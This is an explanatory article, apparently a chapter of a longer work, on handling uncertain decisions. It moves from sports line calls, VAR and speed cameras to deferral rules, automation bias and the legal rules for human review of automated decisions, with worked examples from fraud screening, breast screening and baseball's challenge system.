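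Umpire's call does not apply to where the ball bounced, which the cameras can track. They can't track a path that the batter's leg cut short, so this exception fits a concern about measurement error. But the zone lies entirely on one side of the stumps' edge. If the software projects a miss by even a millimetre, an "out" ruling is overturned, although the ball might well have hit. A margin for measurement error alone would extend to both sides of the edge, so the rule also favours the batter.

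Hawkins says that measurement error was not the reason for umpire's call. In the interview that Wisden reports, he recalled that David Richardson, who was in charge of introducing reviews at the International Cricket Council, had a "tough sell" because umpires did not want technology to show they were wrong. The council already allowed a margin when it assessed its umpires' leg-before decisions, and the first umpire's call zones copied that margin. Hawkins also mentioned a wish to preserve the "fabric of the game", since a ball that would only clip the outside of leg stump had traditionally felt not out. He thought there would probably be no reason for the rule if the system were designed from scratch. Hawkins has an interest in presenting his system as accurate, but the size of the zone supports his account.

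Cricket could give batters the benefit of the doubt and still rule the same way on identical ball tracks. Collins and Evans suggest having the software judge hits against a smaller, virtual set of stumps, or requiring a confidence of perhaps 99.9% for "out". The confidence requirement seems to reflect doubt better, because its margin would be narrow for a well-tracked ball and wide for a poorly tracked one. Umpire's call would still be useful for the few balls that the software tracks badly.

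Collins has proposed a broader principle for all sports, "right if not wrong", under which the official's ruling stands unless a video assistant can quickly show that it was plainly mistaken. He thinks technology should remove the injustices that viewers can see and otherwise keep the professional game as close as possible to the amateur game.

The Premier League's guidance handbook for the 2026/27 season (Premier League, 2026) applies a similar test to fouls and other matters of judgement. The "Referee's Call" stands unless the VAR considers it a clear and obvious error on the evidence readily available. A newer power also favours the player, because the VAR may advise against a second yellow card, which would send the player off, if it was clearly wrong, but may not propose one that the referee failed to give.

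For offside, however, the tolerance favours the attacker whatever the assistant referee decided. Under "right if not wrong", Wirtz's goal would probably not have counted, because the assistant had flagged him and the margin in the pictures was too small to show that the flag was plainly mistaken.

Favouring the first ruling also preserves any systematic error in those rulings. If referees tended to decide slightly too many close fouls in the home team's favour, few of those decisions would be clear and obvious errors, and the VAR would let nearly all of them stand.

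### Where the rule stops working

A benefit-of-the-doubt rule needs a reason to prefer one side. When a veteran wins a doubtful claim, taxpayers share the cost, but a veteran who is wrongly refused bears the loss alone. In tennis, calling every doubtful ball in would help the player who hit it as much as it hurt the opponent. Players take turns hitting, so the gains and losses might even out over a season, as they might between attacking and defending teams in football. Parents in a custody dispute do not take turns, so if their claims are equally strong, a rule that always favoured mothers or fathers would add a bias. The court would do better to look for more evidence.

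A margin can also become the new limit. Once drivers know about it, they can all speed up by its full width and face the same risk of a fine as before. If police act above 52.5 km/h instead of 50, a driver who will accept a 5% risk of a fine can go from about 47.5 to 50, and one who will accept an even chance can go from 50 to 52.5. Adding another margin to protect the drivers now at 52.5 would only encourage them to speed up again. The authorities could set the legal limit lower to allow for this, but they would then be fining people only for speeds well above the number on the sign.

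Footballers can hardly time a run to within 5 cm, so the offside tolerance probably changes their behaviour very little. But it has changed what people argue about, from whether a toenail was offside before 2021 to whether Wirtz was more than 5 cm offside after his goal.

A guard band also gives little protection against an offset its designers did not know about. If the speed camera reads 3 km/h too high, a driver doing 50 gets an average reading of 53, above the 52.5 at which police act, and the chance of a wrongful fine rises from 5% to 63%. Even an offset of 1 km/h, well inside the guard band, would raise it to 16%.

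As with the line calls, averaging several readings would not remove the offset. If police also narrowed the guard band to match the smaller spread of the averages, wrongful fines would become even more likely. A guard band of about 5.5 km/h would restore the intended protection for single readings, but police would need to know the offset to calculate this, and they could then correct the camera instead.

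## Handing uncertain cases to a person

A benefit-of-the-doubt rule settles a close case without gathering more information. A benefits agency can often do better by passing the claim to a caseworker, who can phone the claimant or ask for a missing receipt. Leaving the decision to a person in this way is called deferral, and the share of cases that the system still decides alone is its coverage. Caseworkers' time is limited and expensive, so the agency has to choose which claims to defer.

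### Two thresholds instead of one

Deferral adds a third option to the cost rule. Under that rule, a claim with probability *p* of being fraudulent has an expected cost of *p* × *cFN* if the agency pays it and (1 − *p*) × *cFP* if it stops the payment. Let *d* be the cost of a review, in the same units, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right.

Review is cheaper than paying when *p* is above *d*/*cFN*, and cheaper than stopping when *p* is below 1 − *d*/*cFP*. The agency should therefore defer when:

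*d*/*cFN* < *p* < 1 − *d*/*cFP*

Suppose a wrongful stop is ten times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, so *cFP* is 10 and *cFN* is 1, and a review costs 0.5. The agency should pay when the probability of fraud, *p*, is below 0.5, stop the payment when it is above 0.95, and ask a caseworker in between. Without caseworkers, it would use a single threshold of about 0.91. The review zone extends much further below 0.91 than above it because a change in *p* affects the expected cost of stopping ten times as much as the expected cost of paying. A more expensive review narrows the zone, and at a cost of about 0.91 the two thresholds meet and no claim is worth reviewing.

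The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may reject a case instead of answering. Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of *c* to every rejection. For two categories, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rejection zone as probabilities from *c* to 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the system answers whenever it is more than 80% confident, whether its confidence is 88% or 96%.

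The system therefore needs to put each case on the correct side of the thresholds, but it doesn't need an exact probability for every case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. For example, if only 80% of the claims that software scores at 0.96 are fraudulent, stopping one has an expected cost of 2. The agency would accept that cost to avoid a review costing 0.5.

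Some agencies have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price for each review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that if reviewers are always right and all errors are equally bad, they should start with cases at a probability of 0.5 and work outwards until their time runs out. The automatic decision is most likely to be wrong at 0.5, so a review there prevents the most errors on average. With the unequal losses used here, the most valuable reviews are near 0.91. Before counting its own cost, a review reduces the expected loss by 0.9 at a probability of 0.9, but only by 0.6 at 0.6 and 0.3 at 0.97.

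The reviewers' workload also depends on how many scores fall between the thresholds. Muric and Minton found that most scores in their record-matching system were close to 0 or 1, so few cases were doubtful. A system with many scores in the middle would need far more reviewers at the same thresholds.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Caseworkers also make mistakes. Suppose one wrongly stops 2% of the honest claims she reviews and passes 20% of the fraudulent ones. Her expected mistakes cost (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × 10 + *p* × 0.2 × 1, which is 0.2 for every value of *p*. Adding 0.5 for her time brings the cost of a review to 0.7, and the zone shrinks to values of *p* between 0.7 and 0.93.

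| Probability of fraud | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of stopping | Best choice with a perfect reviewer | Best choice with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.00 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.00 | Review | Pay |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.00 | Review | Review |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | Review | Stop |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Stop | Stop |

Because the expected loss from this caseworker's mistakes is the same on every claim, the agency can keep the simple rule and set a higher penalty for review. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove that this works for any reviewer whose expected loss is constant, and argue that real reviewers are seldom like that. In their example, software that checks for skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse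 at spotting them, the software should decide despite its low confidence.

Madras and colleagues call their alternative *learning to defer*. The software learns from the reviewer's past decisions as well as from the right answers, and hands over a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better. If a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased system should hand over fewer of that group's cases. In tests with simulated reviewers, some biased and some inconsistent, learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

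*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the ideal rule for the simplest setting, in which all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty of its own. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the system's best answer is. If the system is 70% sure, it should defer to an expert who gets 80% of such cases right, but not to one who gets 60% right.

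Mozannar and Sontag also argue against training the software first and adding the deferral rule afterwards. Software with limited capacity that is trained to fit every case may be mediocre on all of them. It would do better if it were fitted mainly to the cases the expert finds hard, with the rest left to the expert. Their method therefore treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. The training score rewards choosing the correct category, and also rewards handing over examples that the expert got right. They prove that this score is best when the software and the expert divide the cases ideally.

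Researchers have since extended the method to teams of experts and to software that performs several tasks at once, according to the review of recent work in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026). Most of these methods assume that an expert's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases the system hands over.

### Reviewers with too many cases

A reviewer with forty cases to finish by the evening will probably make more mistakes than one with ten. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) accounts for this by letting the reviewer's error rates depend on the workload. For each possible workload, the software calculates how much referring each case would reduce the loss at those error rates, and selects the cases with the largest reductions. It then chooses the workload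 with the lowest total loss.

Suppose the caseworker in the earlier example has twice as many claims to review, and as a result wrongly stops 8% of honest claims and passes 40% of fraudulent ones. At a probability of 0.91, where a review is most useful, a review now costs about 0.94 in total, compared with 0.91 for an automatic decision. No claim is worth sending to her anymore, though many were at the lower workload. An agency that widens its review zone to be careful can therefore make its decisions worse.

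Kaza and colleagues tested their rule on a radar simulator. Participants used a given rule to classify moving objects as hostile or not under time pressure. A preliminary experiment measured how their error rates changed with the number of objects. In the main experiment, choosing referrals by expected saving gave significantly better results than a policy that used the same models of human and machine performance but ignored the data on individual objects. That policy is fairly easy to beat, but the result confirms that a reviewer's limited time is better used on doubtful cases.

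The rule also assumes that reviewers don't react to the referral itself, and that the software and the reviewer make mistakes independently of each other. Experiments with people cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

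Researchers assigned 105,934 women to the AI group or to standard double reading in 2021 and 2022, then followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, summarises that analysis.

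| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, so these include the cancers that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them with AI, 82 compared with 93. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That range is below the 20% rise that the trial set out to rule out. The increases in detection and sensitivity are better established. Sánchez notes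 that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI also used a cautious form of deferral. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman by itself and its coverage was zero. It determined only which examinations got a second reading. If standard reading takes two readings per examination, a 44.2% reduction in readings means about 12% of examinations in the AI group got a second one. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

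Some systems decide alone. Sánchez describes software that checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina, without a specialist reviewing its results at the time. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. Suppose a clinic used it on 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the condition, and sent everyone it flagged to an eye specialist. The specialist would see 174 people with the condition and about 74 without it, and could correct those 74 false alarms, but nobody would recheck the 26 people the software had wrongly cleared.

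### What the reviewer is told

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the message shown with a deferred case affects the person who receives it. The researchers used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which wind or heat often triggered when no animal was there. Software sorted the photographs into those with and without animals and deferred the ones it was unsure about. The researchers asked 198 people to judge 80 deferred photographs each. Participants saw no message with a quarter of the photographs, and with the rest they saw that the software had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

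Participants were right 58.4% of the time without a message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the software had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing participants the software's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The harm came from wrong predictions. Compared with no message, a prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the software was right about half of them, so its predictions were worthless on average. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing a prediction would help once the software was right about more than 63% of the deferred cases. An agency could measure its own system's accuracy on deferred cases before deciding what to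 show.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. They gave the same test to two specialists who worked with the photographs. Being told that the software had deferred helped both specialists, but the other effects differed slightly.

The experiment also shows why an agency should measure its reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases. Deferral selects hard cases, so reviewers will usually be less accurate on them than their record on ordinary cases suggests. In older records of the full set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time, and a designer might have expected similar accuracy after deferral. That figure is not directly comparable with the experiment's, because the participants were different people and the researchers had selected the experiment's photographs.

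### Too many cases of one kind

Deferral can also change the mix of cases a reviewer sees. Software usually learns less about rare categories than common ones, so it gives rare cases lower confidence scores and defers a larger share of them. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer category made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer ones. In a benefits agency, people with unusual claims might face review far more often than others and wait longer for their money, even if every final decision were right.

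To see how a lopsided mix of categories affects reviewers, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A deferral method had handed over all the images. One group saw equal numbers of the two kinds, and the other two groups each saw 90% of one kind. Nobody told the participants what the mix was or whether their answers were right.

The balanced group was right 75% of the time, and the lopsided groups 65% and 66%. The lopsided groups made their additional mistakes on the kind of galaxy they saw most often. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% among people who saw few smooth galaxies.

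The lopsided mix mainly moved mistakes from the rare kind of galaxy to the common one. It didn't necessarily make people worse at telling the two apart. The group that saw mostly smooth galaxies got 86% of the non-smooth ones right. If the two kinds counted equally, its accuracy would be 74%, almost the same as the balanced group's. This helps explain why the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the kind of galaxy. But most of the images were of the common kind, so people gave more wrong answers in total, which is what would matter to an agency.

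Pesenti and colleagues suspect a "test-taker's effect". Students who have marked "B" five times running start to doubt the sixth "B", because they expect the answers to vary. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This did not happen in the balanced group. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it needs a separate test.

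Other research has found the opposite error. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss things they rarely see, such as weapons and tumours, which Pesenti and colleagues call the prevalence effect. They know from experience that most bags and scans are clear, whereas the participants sorting galaxies probably expected an even split. If that explains the difference, the direction of the error depends on what reviewers expect. Telling reviewers the true mix, as the researchers suggest, should reduce the test-taker's effect, but it might lead them to approve the rare fraudulent claim.

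Both effects complicate the two-threshold rule. Its thresholds depend on the reviewers' error rates, but moving a threshold changes the mix of cases and therefore the error rates. An agency that moves a threshold has to measure those rates again.

### Overseers and biased recommendations

Many organisations use the software as a decision aid and ask a person to approve or reject every recommendation, instead of deferring only the uncertain cases. The person can then catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence, but only if they are willing to disagree with it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated recommendations too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

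Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased recommendation. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five job applicants, with recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. One applicant was plainly unqualified. The other four, two white and two from another racial group, had equally good résumés, so participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to favour one group. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

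| Recommendation | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Total bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Total bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants chose applicants evenly without AI recommendations, but with a moderately biased AI they reproduced its bias almost exactly. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations picked applicants who went against racial stereotypes up to 13 percentage points more often, although none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

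The design probably made the AI unusually influential. The applicants were equally good and participants had little time, so the AI's recommendation was the only obvious reason to prefer one applicant over another. Participants were also members of the public, and nobody had warned them about the bias.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might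 lead them to discriminate.

These professionals were much more sceptical. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they were no more sceptical of the generic AI, which discriminated, than of the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality, because the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences.

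People followed the AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, but human oversight did not remove the AI's bias in either. A reviewer who often rejects recommendations is useful only if she rejects the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The professionals in the second experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

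Doctors can also make more mistakes when AI is wrong. In the studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Sánchez treats these findings as tentative because they come from single studies or weaker designs.

Reviewers may also lose skill if they rely on software for long enough. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. Other changes over the same period might explain the fall. But if it reflects lost skill, an agency that automates its easy cases could gradually erode the skills its reviewers need for the hard ones.

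### Mistakes that never reach the reviewer

Deferring low-confidence cases to a person works fairly well for random error, because a measurement near the threshold is more likely to be on the wrong side. Systematic error can move a case so far from the threshold that the system decides it wrongly with high confidence and no person reviews it.

Suppose a tennis tournament sent every call with less than 95% confidence to an umpire with high-speed film. With the 4.5 mm standard deviation used earlier, the system would defer any ball measured within about 7.4 mm of the boundary. A ball that was really 1 mm out would escape review and count as in only if random error moved its measured position at least 8.4 mm inward, which happens about 3% of the time. If the computer's model of the court shifted every measurement 5 mm inward, a random error of 3.4 mm would be enough, and the chance would rise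 to 22%. The umpire would not review these wrong calls because the system would report more than 95% confidence in each of them.

Breast screening may offer a real example. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* looked back at scores from the software used in MASAI for another set of women. The software had given its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have had only a single reading. A newer version gave the top score to about 94% of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers than before. Some interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so these lower scores are not necessarily all errors.

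Widening the review zone catches more confident mistakes, but inefficiently. If software gives honest self-employed claimants a 97% probability of fraud because their income is irregular, the agency could raise its upper threshold from 95% to 98%. Caseworkers would then also have to review every correctly flagged claim in that range, and they would still not see an honest claim scored at 99%. If the agency also sends them a random sample of the confident decisions, every such mistake has some chance of being found.

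Even when a case reaches a person, the person may make the same error as the system. In the wildlife experiment, participants who didn't see the software's prediction correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the software had got right, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about as well as a coin toss would do. An animal hidden in long grass, for example, is hard for both people and software to detect. Shared errors can also occur when software learns from the past decisions of the people who now review it, or when both rely on the same incomplete file. Police face searches carry this risk too, because the software tends to return people who look alike.

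Suppose software is wrong about 200 of 1,000 deferred claims, and a caseworker normally gets 90% of claims right. If her mistakes were independent of the software's, she would correct 180 of the 200. If she tended to make mistakes on the same claims as the software, she might correct only 100. Her average accuracy does not show which is true, so the agency has to compare her decisions with a reference standard on the claims that the software got wrong.

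### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Having someone approve every output isn't enough to avoid this rule, because guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

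The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules allow such decisions more widely than before, but people affected by a significant one can still ask for a human to intervene.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The requirement was due to take effect for most such systems in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027.

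These tests are hard to apply to a single decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 requires overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. An overseer in hiring must therefore consider discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and cannot rely only on the supplier's statistical measure of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that automation bias influenced the decision. In its summary of the experiment with banking and human resources professionals, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

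An organisation can still check whether its reviewers are exercising judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and have enough time to think. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with the system. If caseworkers overturn 2% of the system's recommendations, but an audit finds that 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the caseworkers are missing at least four out of five mistakes.

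## Looking again: repeat measurements, video replays and challenges

An organisation can also look at a doubtful case again before anyone rules on it. A second look helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first look's errors. Suppose three line judges each call 90% of close balls correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the three make all the same errors, perhaps because the same low sun blinds them, the majority is right 90% of the time, which is no better than one judge.

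Most panels fall in between. If half of each judge's errors are on balls that all three get wrong, and the other half are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Adding more judges would raise that to 95% at most.

Voting can make a systematic error worse. Suppose people call fast, skidding balls correctly only 40% of the time, because the balls look out even when they touch the line. A majority of three judges would be right about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges only about 2%.

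### Three kinds of second look

People use "looking again" for three different things:

- **Running the same evidence through the same system.** A computer that recalculates a bounce from stored images gives the same answer as before, including the effect of any misplaced baseline. A person who watches the same footage twice may correct a lapse of attention, but not a poor camera angle.
- **Examining the same event with a different instrument.** An umpire can inspect the mark on a clay court, or cameras can check a call that an umpire made by eye.
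- **Holding the event again.** Players can replay a point, and a driver can give a second breath sample.

A different instrument can still share the first one's errors. Collins and Evans report an argument from Hawk-Eye's makers that a skidding ball that landed in can appear to be out on an ordinary television replay, as it can to a line judge. If so, an official who checked such a call on television would repeat the line judge's mistake with more confidence. High-speed film would be a better check because it can show the ball's contact with the ground, which both the line judge and the replay miss.

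Repeating an event gives people information about the original case only if what they want to measure is still there. A driver's blood alcohol changes little in a few minutes, so a second breath sample measures nearly the same quantity. Replaying a point, however, gives no information about the disputed ball.

### When a replayed point is fair

Nadal's ball in the 2007 final shows how replaying the point compares with the other options Collins and Evans list for a doubtful line call. Hawk-Eye measured the ball as 1 mm in, which, under the earlier assumptions, gave 59% confidence that it was in. Federer was serving, so we'll assume he would have won a replayed point 65% of the time.

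| Rule | Chance that the point goes to the player who had won it |
|---|---|
| Always in | 59% |
| Always out | 41% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Replay | 47% |
| Umpire decides | Depends on how well umpires judge such balls |

For a ball measured 1 mm out, the first two figures would swap, so over many close calls a fixed rule would be right about half the time, as would a replay. Following the measurement would be right 59% of the time for either ball, so accuracy is no reason to prefer a replay.

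The reason would have to be that people accept it more readily. Collins and Evans think most neutral viewers of the final would have been happier with a replay than with the "in" call. They also point out that tennis already settles its closest calls more or less by chance, though this is not acknowledged.

Replaying a point is fair to a player if it leaves her chance of winning the point roughly unchanged. Let *q* be the probability that she had already won the point, and *w* her chance of winning the replayed point. Replaying the point changes her chance from *q* to *w*. If the evidence is evenly balanced and the players are well matched, both are near one half. If she had almost certainly won, replaying the point lowers her chance from nearly 1 to *w*.

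### The Wimbledon outage

On 6 July 2025, in Wimbledon's first year without line judges, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was serving to Britain's Sonay Kartal in the fourth round on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova had game point when Kartal hit a backhand beyond the baseline. The electronic system made no call.

The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and telephoned the officials who monitor the system. He then announced that the system had failed to track the ball and ordered the players to replay the point, although television pictures showed the ball landing out. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, so she led 5–4 instead of trailing 4–5. "They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire. She recovered to win the match 7–6, 6–4.

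The All England Club, which runs the tournament, said that operators had mistakenly turned off the tracking on part of the server's side of the court for one game. The system missed three calls there. Nobody had told Helwerth that the tracking was off. He made the first two calls himself and stopped play on the third. The club apologised to both players and changed the system so that operators could no longer turn off the tracking manually.

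Under the rules, the umpire could have called the ball out himself, and the point was to be replayed only if he could not tell. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he too had thought it was out. If she had a 60% chance of winning a point on her serve, replaying the point reduced her chance of winning the game on that point from near certainty to 60%. The officials had a different instrument available, the television pictures, but no procedure for using it on a line call.

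Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system called "fault" in the middle of a rally, on a forehand that had landed well inside the court. The club said the system had not registered the start of the point because Fritz had started his serve while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court. The umpire again ordered the point replayed. The decision was better justified this time, because the false call had stopped the rally before either player had won it, and no video could have shown who would have won.

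### Baseball lets the players ask

In both Wimbledon matches, the officials decided whether to look again. A challenge system instead lets the people affected by a ruling request a review. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, introduced one in 2026 for the most frequent ruling in the game. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind him calls it a "strike" if it passed through an area above home plate called the strike zone, and a "ball" if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base.

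Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system, the umpire still makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it by tapping his cap or helmet. Twelve Hawk-Eye cameras track each pitch, and the ruling appears on the scoreboard within about 15 seconds (MLB, 2025). Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A team that enters an extra inning with none left gets one more.

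The player has about two seconds to decide whether to challenge and is not allowed to take advice, according to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026). MLB delays its public pitch data and the broadcast picture of the zone so that nobody can tell the player whether the call was right. The league chose two challenges per team because most fans in its surveys wanted no more than four a game in total. Minor-league games averaged 3.9 challenges when each team had two and 5.8 when each had three.

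During the 2026 regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and overturned 5,686 calls (54%), according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) points out that catchers watch the pitch from directly behind the plate, whereas batters see it from the side and pitchers are still moving when it arrives. Skill also varied among catchers. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges as a catcher, while Francisco Alvarez of the New York Mets won 47%.

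A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement, because a player has to weigh the same kind of costs as a system with a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the umpire was wrong, *G* the value of reversing the call and *V* the value of keeping the challenge for later. By the cost rule, a challenge is worthwhile when:

*p* > *V* / (*G* + *V*)

If the two values are equal, the player should be more than 50% sure before challenging. In a team's last turn to bat, a saved challenge may be worth nothing, so the player should challenge even if the chance of success is small. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players something similar: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have."

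The season's figures fit this. KSL reports a success rate of 61% in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, which had more challenges than any other inning. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, players had won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter by mid-June, but only 38% when the next call would put him out or send him to first base. Runs gained are therefore a better measure of a team's skill than its success rate. Cincinnati gained the most over the season, a net 16.8 runs, and Cleveland lost the most, a net 13.4.

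Players also became more willing to challenge calls. Challenges rose from 3.76 a game in March to 4.61 in September, and teams challenged even more often in the postseason, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters were also more successful with their challenges than in the regular season. In one playoff game, players challenged 12 of umpire Lance Barrett's calls and got 10 overturned.

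### Rulings inside the margin of error

The cameras' ruling is final no matter how close the pitch is. *MLB 2026* (Passan, 2026) gives the league's stated margin of error as about one-sixth of an inch, or 4 mm. Of the first 175 challenges, 12 involved pitches closer than that to the edge of the strike zone, and 42 were decided by less than half an inch.

The "margin of error" of one-sixth of an inch is close to the median error that the league reported from spring training, so about half of all errors are larger. League officials said that 95% of errors were within 0.39 inches and 99% within 0.48. This is consistent with theScore, which reported in 2025 that the error could reach half an inch and that this worried players.

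If the errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are within 0.39 inches, the standard deviation is about 0.2 inches. A pitch that the cameras place 0.1 inches outside the zone then has about a 69% chance of really being outside. If the umpire called it a strike, the system overturns the call. In a comparable case, cricket's "umpire's call" rule would let the original ruling stand.

When MLB grades its umpires, it does not count calls within a buffer around the edge of the strike zone as mistakes, because the measurement is uncertain. The challenge system has no such buffer. The sports site Defector considers it philosophically wrong always to defer to the machine, but accepts that a human would be no more accurate on pitches within a sixth of an inch of the edge. If umpires do no better than a coin toss on such pitches, letting their calls stand would lower the chance of a correct ruling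 from 69% to 50%.

An undetected offset would reverse the comparison, as it did with the line calls. If the cameras in one stadium placed every pitch 0.2 inches too far outside, the 69% would fall to 31%, and a player who challenged again the next inning would get the same error.

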